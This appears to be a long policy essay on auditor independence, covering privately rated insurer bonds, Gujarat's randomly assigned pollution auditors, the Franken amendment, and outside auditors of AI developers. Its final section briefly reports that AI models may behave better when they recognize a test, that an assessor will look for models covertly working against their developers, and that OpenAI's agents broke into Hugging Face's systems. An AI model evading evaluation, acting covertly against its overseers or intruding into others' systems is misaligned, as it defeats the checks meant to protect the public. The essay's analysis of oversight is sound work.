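The average charge rose only slightly, by 0.37 points for the most affected tenth of large insurers and by 0.17 points for the least affected tenth. The estimate therefore implies a difference of only about two percentage points of assets between the two groups. Gschossmann and colleagues call the effect sizable. They estimate that by the end of 2024 the reform had created about $33 billion of extra demand for privately placed, privately rated debt, or about 8% of all the privately rated bonds that life insurers held.

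The reform therefore explains only part of the growth. But these estimates compare insurers with one another, so they do not measure any motive that all insurers share, such as the wish to hold less capital against the same bond.

By 2025 the link between the reform and private letter ratings had disappeared among large insurers. Drexler and Polacek suggest that the NAIC's demand that agencies explain their reasoning had made inflated grades harder to get. Insurers less affected by the reform may instead have caught up, which would fit the continued growth in holdings.

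### Default risk and the cost of selling

Drexler and Polacek then compared the interest on about 57,000 bonds that life insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds of the same grade, after adjusting for features such as maturity and seniority. Among publicly rated bonds, that is about the difference between A-minus and BBB-minus, three notches lower.

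If all of that premium compensated insurers for default risk, private ratings would be about three notches too high. But investors also want extra interest on bonds that are hard to sell, and a credit rating is not supposed to measure that. Drexler and Polacek therefore looked at defaults and resale prices separately.

The researchers counted a bond as defaulted if an insurer placed it in the NAIC's lowest category, for grades of CC and below. Across the sample, privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than comparable public ones. That is close to the difference in default rates between BBB and BBB-minus bonds over three years, so they describe it as one notch of ratings inflation. They report a gap of 1.3 percentage points, or three notches, for investment-grade bonds, but that test used the safer half of the sample, divided at BBB-plus, so it left out the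 lowest investment grades.

To estimate the cost of illiquidity, the researchers studied how prices changed when insurers sold bonds. If insurers sold their entire holding of an issue, the extra yield buyers demanded was 36 basis points higher for privately rated bonds than for public ones. A wider gap between the original and resale prices added another 11 points, but this was not statistically significant. Together with the extra yield that public bonds pay for one notch of risk, these figures account for most of the premium.

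| Part of the extra interest | Basis points |
|---|---|
| One notch of default risk, from BBB to BBB-minus | 57 |
| Difficulty of selling | 47 |
| Unexplained | 22 |
| Total | 126 |

The division is rough because only 64 of the privately rated bonds defaulted and the result for the whole sample was only weakly significant. The private rating letters may also cause some of the illiquidity, since a buyer who can't see or doesn't trust a rating will offer less for the bond.

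When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds that paid similar interest, rather than bonds with the same grade, the difference in defaults between privately and publicly rated bonds almost disappeared. Buyers had apparently judged the risk correctly and asked for enough interest to cover it, even though the inflated grades caused the capital formula to understate it.

Mortgage investors before 2008 often believed inflated ratings and lost money. A life insurer can recognize that a rating is inflated and still benefit from it, because the investment earns higher interest while the rating lowers the insurer's capital requirement. Having investors pay for ratings therefore protects the public only if those investors want accurate ones. Egan-Jones's early subscribers had reason to want accuracy, and the earlier evidence that investor-paid ratings tended to be stricter came largely from ratings sold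 to customers like them.

### Where the studies disagree

Both the Columbia and Chicago researchers found that private ratings understate risk and that insurers facing higher charges bought more of them. But the Columbia study's estimate of the average error is two to three times as large as the Chicago study's.

In the Columbia study, the same-issuer gap was concentrated below investment grade. Drexler and Polacek found no gap among those bonds, where 0.80% of privately rated bonds defaulted each year, compared with 0.87% of public ones. They did find one among investment-grade bonds, where the rates were 0.43% and 0.09%.

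The two studies measured different outcomes, since an insurer can write down a bond that never reaches the lowest category. Drexler and Polacek also left bonds below BB-minus out of their main default test. Their investment-grade result is based on only 34 private and 53 public defaults, so a few more defaults could change it noticeably.

The disagreement affects how seriously to take KBRA's reply. If the error is mostly below investment grade, KBRA is right that the $4.5 billion estimate extrapolates from a tenth of the market to the rest. If Drexler and Polacek are right, the average error is smaller but occurs in the grades where insurers hold most of their privately rated investments.

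In a third comparison, Gschossmann and colleagues looked at privately and publicly rated bonds issued by the same company in the same quarter. The private ones had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower. Privately rated bonds are more often backed by collateral, which could justify a better grade, but the researchers adjusted for such features. The private bonds also paid about 95 basis points more than public bonds with the same grade. Safer bonds would normally pay less, though some of the difference may again reflect illiquidity.

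After the reform, the most affected insurers' portfolios appeared to become safer, but about half of that improvement disappeared when Gschossmann and colleagues corrected for inflated private ratings.

One notch is therefore a cautious estimate of the average inflation, and some bonds' ratings are probably inflated by more. None of these studies can show how reliable private letter ratings would be in a severe credit slump.

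### The SEC and Egan-Jones

The SEC can restrict what an agency rates and for whom. In one of two orders about Egan-Jones on 23 March 2026, it refused the agency a temporary exemption from the 10% limit on revenue from a single client. A client had asked for an unexpected number of ratings late in 2025, which would have put Egan-Jones over the limit.

Egan-Jones (2026) replied that the refusal "only has the effect of stifling increased competition". Its founder, Sean Egan, added that there are fewer conflicts when investors pay. The company also cited its size, which it put at 0.67% of the market by value. That is a fair point, since the SEC had once exempted KBRA from the same rule.

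Egan's argument about investors is less convincing, because a life insurer that supplies a tenth of an agency's revenue can threaten to leave over a low grade, as mortgage banks did. Gschossmann and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Bonsall and others that found Egan-Jones's ratings were biased towards optimism.

The other March order began a formal review of Egan-Jones's application to resume rating government debt and asset-backed securities. The company had lost both registrations after agreeing to an 18-month ban, reported in Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Temporarily Bars Major NRSRO from Rating ABS issuers*. In a March statement, Egan-Jones (2026) said its return would "enhance competition in the marketplace".

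On 12 August the SEC rejected the application, ruling that it contained inaccurate information about Egan-Jones's asset-backed ratings (Corso, 2026, *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS*). Egan-Jones said it expected to resolve any concerns. On 7 October it announced that it had hired a former branch chief from the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings as senior director of ratings (Jarvis, 2026, *Egan-Jones Taps Ex-SEC Examiner To Oversee Ratings*).

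The August decision did little to restrict private rating letters on corporate loans. Egan-Jones kept its registrations to rate companies, banks and insurers, and the NAIC still recognizes its ratings.

### What the insurance commissioners can do

The commissioners have more direct power over private ratings because they decide which ratings count towards an insurer's capital. They have approved a procedure for state regulators and NAIC staff to challenge individual grades. Staff can compare a grade with other agencies' grades for similar bonds, check whether the bond pays unusually high interest for its grade, or analyse the bond themselves. Drexler and Polacek give the starting date as 1 January 2026, but KBRA's *Private Credit* says the start was delayed.

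Checking the interest rate is sensible, since Drexler and Polacek found that it predicted defaults better than private grades did. But the staff would have to allow for illiquidity, or they could challenge an accurate grade on a bond that is merely hard to sell.

The bigger difficulty is a shortage of analysts. According to Swedroe's summary, the volume of privately rated securities for the Securities Valuation Office to review has grown more than tenfold since 2018, while its number of analysts has barely changed. The number of filings left unfinished at the end of the year has risen from about 800 to more than 2,000.

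Some checks come from within the industry. Brett Lousararian of SLC Management says in Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) that some insurers refuse to use smaller agencies because of the scrutiny they attract. When S&P rates an insurer and doubts another agency's rating of a bond the insurer holds, it substitutes its own assessment. An inflated rating is therefore less useful to an insurer that also needs a good rating from S&P, although S&P has a commercial interest in doubting its competitors.

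The NAIC also plans to vet the agencies themselves. In June 2026 it was inviting comments on a process that could bar agencies whose ratings had persistent problems. By late September it had given more details of its plans to tighten oversight of ratings and private credit, according to Beinsure's *NAIC tightens oversight of private credit and insurer investments* (2026).

Vetting agencies would take fewer staff than challenging thousands of bonds one at a time. Agencies would also have more to lose, because an agency whose ratings no longer counted would have little to sell to insurers. But the NAIC would have to compare each agency's ratings with later losses, which takes years of data. It would also have to stand by its findings when the agencies objected, which it did not do with its 2024 report.

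## Auditors assigned at random in Gujarat

American insurance commissioners can refuse to count an agency's ratings, but insurers still choose among the remaining agencies. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator let researchers test what happens when companies can't choose their auditors. For two years, about half the factories in a trial were randomly assigned auditors. Auditors became much less likely to report that a plant met legal pollution limits when it didn't, and the dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution.

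The trial also changed auditors' pay and who checked their work, so the lottery may not explain all of the results. Gujarat later adopted the lottery statewide, but by 2019 it had not introduced the independent checks. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar way of choosing rating agencies, but it never took effect.

### Readings just below the limit

In 1995 farmers sued the Gujarat government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court then ordered plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, whose staff were supposed to visit in three seasons, sample waste water and boiler smoke, and send the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

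The scheme had safeguards that would look strict in financial auditing. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, whereas British companies can keep an auditor for 20. The board could also strike off auditors who filed false reports and close plants that broke their pollution limits.

But dozens of audit firms competed for the work on price. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time). Plants paid 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

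The researchers checked the auditors' figures with back-checks, in which a second team measured the same pollutants at the same places. For dust from boilers, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while 59% were over it in the back-checks. Auditors reported 73% of plants as between three quarters of the limit and the limit, but 19% of back-checks fell in that range. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

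Some of this gap could have arisen even if the auditors were honest. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were, so a plant could have run its filters just for the day of the audit. But that doesn't explain why the back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some auditors had apparently written down a figure just inside the limit for both clean and dirty plants, which was cheaper than taking measurements.

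### The trial

The trial covered all 473 plants that the researchers identified as eligible for private audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before.

Each plant in the new system had to use the auditor that the researchers randomly assigned to it. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

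In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The researchers ranked auditors by the average difference between their readings and the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000, but an auditor that fell from the top group to the bottom lost a third of its fee.

| Result | Plant hired its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
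|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely shown as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Plants' actual readings within the limit about six months later | 57% | 60% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Some continued under the new system, where auditors reported dust readings just below the limit at 39% of plants, while back-checks found such readings at 14%.

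Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of that came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The three-point difference in the last row could easily be chance, but that row counts only plants that crossed the legal limit, and most of the improvement happened far above it.

One standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30, but a plant could cut its pollution by that much and still exceed the limit.

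The dirtiest plants responded most because they had the most to lose from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, the board ordered or threatened a closure or power cut less than 10% of the time. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time.

*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, reports a 28% fall in emissions. However, a few plants that had kept their own auditors had extremely high readings, and when Duflo and her colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 standard deviations to 0.11. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations. The plants with randomly assigned auditors probably did pollute less, but it is hard to say how much less.

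### The same auditors under both systems

The reports may have been more honest because more honest firms volunteered for the new system. The researchers could test this because auditors with spare capacity could also take ordinary clients. Nine of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second.

Across all audit firms, readings were 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance when the researchers had assigned the auditor. When Duflo and colleagues compared each audit firm only with itself, the difference was 18 points. The same firms gave stricter reports on plants that could not dismiss them than on plants that could. If the new system had simply attracted honest firms, the difference should have shrunk or vanished when each firm was compared with itself.

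This comparison doesn't adjust for how much each plant actually polluted. The plants in the new system had become cleaner, which should have made their reports look better, so the 18 points may be an underestimate. A stricter test used the back-checks to measure each firm's errors, then compared those errors between the two systems. The difference was in the same direction, but the test had far fewer readings and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

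The test also compares firms rather than individual auditors, so a firm with several teams could have sent its most careful one to the assigned plants. Even then, the firm would have been choosing where to be careful based on who was paying and checking, so replacing bad firms with good ones would not have solved the problem.

Character may still have mattered a little, since a separate paper by the same researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in the old market. But that reward was evidently too small to keep most reports honest. The accountants who judged ambiguous cases for Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore also changed their answers when they imagined a different employer, though they had nothing to gain. The Gujarat auditors, by contrast, had money at stake and often seem to have known that their figures were false.

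### Which change did the work?

The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, but they argued that the changes depended on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. With back-checks alone, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, because plants still hire them. An assigned auditor whose work nobody checks can take a bribe.

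The accuracy bonus is the only part of the new system with some separate evidence of its effect. Pollution reported under the new system fell gradually during the first year, as the plants grew cleaner. It then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began at the start of the second year, while reports on the other plants hardly changed. The researchers did not randomize the timing of the bonus, so something else that changed then could explain the jump, though there is no obvious candidate.

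Back-checks may also have helped on their own. A tentative analysis suggests that audit firms that had recently had a reading back-checked became more accurate even at plants under the old system, which still chose their own auditors.

Back-checks work well here because pollution is easy to measure again. If an auditor falsifies readings at ten plants and each has a 20% chance of a back-check, there is about an 89% chance that at least one is checked. A single mismatch is weak evidence, since a plant's emissions vary from day to day, but that variation can't explain why an auditor's readings are lower than the back-checks at plant after plant. Back-checks raise the probability of exposure in the earlier inequality and cut the delay to a couple of weeks.

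Parts of a financial audit can be checked the same way. A second firm could have asked the Singapore bank about Wirecard's accounts in an afternoon. Credit ratings mostly can't be checked like this, because a second analyst can only offer another opinion about whether a ten-year bond will default.

The trial also relied on a regulator that could punish plants. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off electricity or water to about one plant in ten. If the board had ignored the new reports, plants would have had no reason to spend money on cleaner waste water, even with more truthful auditors.

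An Indian policy blogger, gulzar05 (2015), objected that the result was obvious and the old system was a straw man. He pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random to small public works such as school buildings. He is right that the old system was so bad that almost any serious reform would have improved it, and large gains are unlikely where auditors already do most of their job. But nobody could have guessed the size of the effect in advance, and Gujarat had kept the old system for more than a decade despite its obvious flaws.

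### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission and could not start until January 2015. Since March 2015, software has matched auditors to plants at random across the state, so neither the plants nor the board's officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. The board was still allotting auditors this way for the 2020–21 audit year (Simpliance, *Gazette Notifications*, 2020).

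J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced in 2015 that auditors' work would also be double-checked. In 2019, 3ie, which had helped fund the trial, found that the board's staff read the audit reports themselves but nobody repeated measurements at the plants. A former official said the board had adopted the practicable suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspected that the reason was a shortage of money and staff, or resistance from existing auditors. 3ie's description of the reform does not mention a bonus for accuracy either.

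Gujarat kept the lottery and the fixed fee, but dropped or postponed the two parts that rewarded accuracy directly. An assigned auditor no longer needs to please a plant to get hired again, but it can still save money by inventing readings, and a plant can still offer it a bribe. The trial offers no evidence on how well this reduced version works.

Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered Gujarat's model but did not adopt it. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued nationwide rules for private environmental auditors. The rules require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. They also allow auditors to do audits that a company commissions, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reported that nearly half the posts at India's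 state pollution boards were vacant, so many boards might struggle to act on an honest report.

The rules also create an agency to certify auditors, monitor their work and discipline them. Debadityo Sinha of the think tank Vidhi Legal told Mongabay India that without independence the agency could give way to industry or government. According to Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms*, the ministry gave the job to the National Productivity Council, whose president is the commerce minister and which falls under the government department that promotes industry. The council's main purpose is to help the businesses whose auditors it will supervise, though this doesn't prove that it is biased.

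### The Franken amendment

After the failure of mortgage ratings, Senator Al Franken of Minnesota proposed that banks no longer choose the agencies that rated their structured securities, such as mortgage bonds and CDOs. The Senate approved his amendment to the Dodd-Frank bill in May 2010, by 64 to 35. A new board under the SEC, with investors in the majority, would have assigned an agency to give each security its first rating, though the bank would still have paid the fee.

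A banker could then no longer punish a strict agency by taking the next deal elsewhere. But the amendment let a bank buy more ratings after the first. If the assigned agency rated a deal AA, the bank could still pay another to rate it AAA, although investors would at least have seen both ratings.

One objection was that weak agencies would be guaranteed work. An agency that gets its deals by lottery has little incentive to do good analysis. Gujarat's trial dealt with this through back-checks and bonuses, but a ratings board would have had to wait for defaults. Suppose a careful agency's BBB securities have a 2% chance of defaulting within five years and a lax agency's have a 4% chance. With 200 securities each, the careful agency should expect four defaults and the lax one eight. If defaults were independent, the careful agency would have six or more about a fifth of the time, and the lax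 one would have six or fewer about 30% of the time. After five years, the board could easily still be unsure which agency was more careful. Structured securities also tend to default together, which makes an agency's record even harder to interpret.

The other objection was that the board would be captured. Agencies would lobby it because it controlled so much of their income, and banks would lobby it to put lenient agencies on its approved list. Giving investors a majority on the board may not have protected it much, since some investors, such as life insurers, have also wanted generous ratings. A pure lottery like Gujarat's leaves a board with few decisions to lobby over, but it also gives bad agencies as much work as good ones. If the board instead gives more work to agencies it thinks are better, agencies and banks have more reason to lobby it.

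Congress did not enact the amendment. Section 939F of the final act instead required the SEC to study the idea and then create an assignment system as it judged necessary or appropriate. The SEC staff published its study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, in December 2012, and the commissioners expressed no view on it. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff compared an assignment system with two alternatives, strengthening an existing rule meant to help agencies rate a bank's securities without being hired by the bank, and paying agencies in ways that rewarded accuracy. The staff did not choose among these options and recommended a roundtable. The SEC held one on 14 May 2013 but did not go on to create an assignment system.

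The SEC could have tried assigning rating agencies to a random half of new deals, as Gujarat did with auditors for its factories. Defaults would have taken years, but within months the SEC could have compared the cushions that assigned and chosen agencies demanded on similar loans. A difference would have shown how much banks gained from choosing their agency, but not which cushion was right.

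## Auditors of AI developers

Six large American technology companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors for their AI by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the biggest developers from 2028. Under both arrangements, the developer chooses the auditor, as Enron did, and no second team repeats the auditor's checks.

The best known of the organizations that now do most of this work are a government institute and a non-profit. Unlike Andersen, neither relies on fees from the companies it tests, but both rely on those companies for access.

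### What an outside evaluator does

Some evaluators test a developer's AI model for dangerous abilities. They might ask it to break into a computer network built for the test, or see how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. A test that finds no danger can reassure people too much. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who runs the test 300 times has about a 74% chance of never seeing it, and the public may then use the model millions of times a day. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better during it, much as a factory in Gujarat could run its filters only on the day of the audit.

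Evaluators also check a developer's claims about its safeguards. If a developer says its monitoring software catches AI agents that exceed their instructions, an evaluator can stage 100 such incidents and count how many the software catches.

The third kind of work is inspecting the company's procedures, such as whether it ran the tests its safety plan required before releasing the model and whether anyone with authority read the results. This kind is the closest to a financial audit. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, promises in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that AI auditors "will act like financial accounting firms". The comparison is less reassuring than it was probably meant to be, because companies pay the firms that audit their accounts.

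### Who does the work now

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Taxpayers fund it, so a developer can't threaten to take its business elsewhere. But no British law obliges a developer to let the institute test an unreleased model. Companies give it access voluntarily and could stop.

METR, an American non-profit research group, is funded mainly by donations. It has said it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although they have given it free access and computing credits. Even so, METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The review had an innocent reason, because METR had seen confidential information. But a company with that power can still delay or soften a report, and readers learn of it only if the evaluator tells them.

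Access can put the same pressure on evaluators like these as a fee. A group that studies unreleased models cannot do its work if developers shut it out, so it has a reason not to be harsh. The pressure is probably weaker than it was on David Duncan at Andersen, whose career depended on Enron. A developer that shut out a respected evaluator would also look as if it had something to hide.

Commercial firms are also entering the business. They include Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity and now sells AI assurance, and EY, one of the Big Four.

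In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for long periods, and OpenAI promised to do the same. In November OpenAI named its first four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs, and can talk to the engineers responsible.

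Their jobs differ. Apollo will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, and will judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess both alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will help to analyse and debug models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings. That makes Goodfire partly a consultant, so it would be badly placed to judge later whether the training it had helped with was safe.

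This is far more than an outsider could learn by testing a released product. But OpenAI chose all four assessors, and access alone doesn't protect them. They also need to know that OpenAI can't end the work early or hold back an embarrassing finding. OpenAI says longer "embedded engagements" will come later. An evaluator who stays for a year will understand the company much better than a visitor, but will also socialize with the people whose work is under review.

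### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only state that requires audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Campaigners wanted audits in both laws, but legislators removed them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

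The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as bill SB 315, covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 1 January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

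That would prevent the crudest kind of bribe, but Andersen's audit fee didn't depend on the result either, at least on paper. Enron had power over Andersen because it could hire another auditor the next year, and an Illinois developer will have the same power. The Act sets no minimum or maximum term for an auditor. It also doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the client plainly counts, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract does.

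The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, explains any important departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Compliance mainly means following the developer's own safety framework, a published plan for handling catastrophic risks. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer set the danger levels. For example, a framework might require extra safeguards only when a model can carry out a major cyberattack from start to finish without help. A company whose model can manage nine steps out of ten could then skip the safeguards and still get a clean report.

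The SEC's oversight of rating methods has the same gap. But the frameworks are public, so outsiders can at least read them and object to weak ones.

Illinois has better rules on publication. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish it with a summary and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The report must name the people who did the audit, describe their methods and disclose their conflicts of interest. In both the published copy and the state's, the developer can black out trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

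The Act's penalties are small. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

The public also would not easily find out about careless work. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the yearly public summary will be anonymous. State officials could match incidents to auditors and learn which clean audits were wrong, but investors, customers and other developers mostly could not, so an auditor with a bad record might lose little business over it.

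### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires an AI developer to have an audit.

SB 813 sets up a system of state approval for auditors. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows a company to pay for its own assessment at reasonable market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The organizations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on changes in their funding, but they don't have to report what they found at each company. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, calls it a voluntary framework.

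An earlier version of the bill would have given developers a stronger reason to take part. If a state-approved private body had certified a model and someone later sued over harm the model caused, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only one piece of evidence in such a case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the change.

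Dropping the presumption was probably wise. The presumption would have made a certificate valuable even if it meant nothing, as the old rules did for an investment-grade rating, and developers would have had a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The attorney general would have had to approve each certifier's plan, which might have limited the damage. Without the presumption, however, a voluntary audit has little legal benefit and may attract mainly the developers who least need one.

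The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the AI controls a company needs to comply with California law must register with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has some good rules on independence. An auditor can't review a system it helped to build, and can't assign anyone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. It must state in its report what it was unable to examine. Anyone can report misconduct to the state, which can investigate and remove an auditor from the register.

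But registration doesn't test an auditor's skill. An applicant supplies its qualifications, its procedures and a description of its services in up to 500 words. The audit report goes to the audited company, which has no duty to publish it. The legislature also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier version barred them from doing so for a year after the audit, while the final version bars them only from seeking or accepting a job during it. An auditor who hopes to work for an AI company can therefore give it a favorable audit and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

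Licensed accountants need only follow their own profession's standards for the law to treat them as meeting its independence rules. The state must also send complaints about them to the accountancy board. The profession's standards are older and more detailed than anything AI evaluators have, but they were mostly in force when Andersen audited Enron.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company promised to monitor its models and to check that the monitoring works, first with an internal team and then with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump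 and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An independent committee of each company's board receives the reports and must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. On 3 December they agreed with the administration to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will aim to have the board committees meet by then too. So each company will choose its auditor before it has to settle the standards the auditor will check.

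Reporting to independent directors is better than reporting to the managers who built the model, but Enron's directors did little when Andersen warned them. The accord's four commitments don't require a company to publish anything, so the public might never learn of a similar warning about an AI model.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the report | Does anyone repeat the checks? |
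|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Public and state, after redactions | No provision |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Developer may | No rule for individual reports | No provision |
| California AB 1405 | Audited company, from a state register | Audited company may | Audited company | Only if the state investigates a complaint |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer, which hires the auditor | Committee of the developer's board | No provision |

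Some auditors have complained about the lack of rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by another auditor, argued that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers' firms would probably gain from rules that kept out cheaper competitors. But the danger of undercutting is real, as Gujarat's cut-price factory audits showed.

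### A market with very few clients

An auditor that specializes in frontier AI can't have the thousands of clients that the large rating agencies had, so it can't easily afford to lose one. If one firm audited all six companies that signed the accord, charged them equally and did no other work, each company would supply about 17% of its revenue, which is above the SEC's 10% limit for rating agencies. If three firms split the work evenly, each firm would get half its revenue from each of its two clients.

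More competition could therefore make the auditors weaker, even if none of them lowered its prices or standards. Large accounting firms are less exposed because they have many other clients, but they also want to sell advice. In November 2026, EY was already offering boards guidance on the accord in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). General guidance doesn't harm independence, but if EY went on to design a developer's controls, that developer would have one fewer auditor to choose from.

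Paying auditors from a shared fund, as in the Gujarat trial, would remove their direct dependence on the developers they audit. Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act, and a legislature could collect audit fees the same way. It would also have to decide who picks the auditors.

### Standards, skills and secrets

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues borrow more carefully from financial auditing. They want auditors to have secure access to confidential information and to check a developer's claims and practices against common standards. They propose four levels of assurance, from a limited inspection of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor.

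The levels would help a reader judge how much weight to give a clean report. At present, a developer can advertise either a week of testing through the public version of a product or a year inside the company as an audit. But a level describes only how thoroughly the auditor could investigate, and an auditor with excellent access can still be afraid of losing the client.

One common reply is that there aren't enough qualified people. MultiState calculated that Illinois had allowed about a year and a half to build the expertise its audits will need, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that training more evaluators may not be enough, because the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A financial auditor in 2026 can use techniques that would have made sense in 1990, while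 an AI evaluator's best test may be too easy within a year. These problems are a good reason to start with modest audits but a poor reason to let developers choose their auditors, since scarce evaluators could just as well work for a public body.

Developers also have secrets to protect, and some of that secrecy benefits the public. A stolen copy of a powerful model could be dangerous, and so could a report explaining how to get past its safeguards. The Illinois General Assembly therefore lets developers require auditors to work on their premises and forbid them to copy, keep or take notes on what they see.

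Those restrictions make it hard for anyone to check the auditor's work later. PCAOB inspectors can judge a financial audit because the auditor has to keep the evidence behind its opinion. An Illinois auditor may keep almost no evidence. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep such evidence for ten years, but only from 2029 and only for audits under California law.

Repeating a test of a model should be fairly easy if the developer keeps the version that was tested. A second team could rerun the test within days, in the same building and under the same restrictions, without publishing any of the developer's secrets. Suppose the auditor reports that a model broke its instructions in 2% of 500 trials, and the second team runs the same trials and finds 5%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 100, so someone should ask the auditor to explain it. It would be much harder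 to repeat an auditor's judgment that a company's managers take safety seriously.

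## Whether competing AI providers would check one another

The team that repeats an auditor's tests could come from a competing AI provider instead of another audit firm. A competitor already employs people who know how to test models, doesn't need the tested company's fees, and might win customers by finding a problem.

Competition could also protect people by letting them compare several AI systems' answers to the same question, and by letting a provider that gives honest advice take business from one that doesn't.

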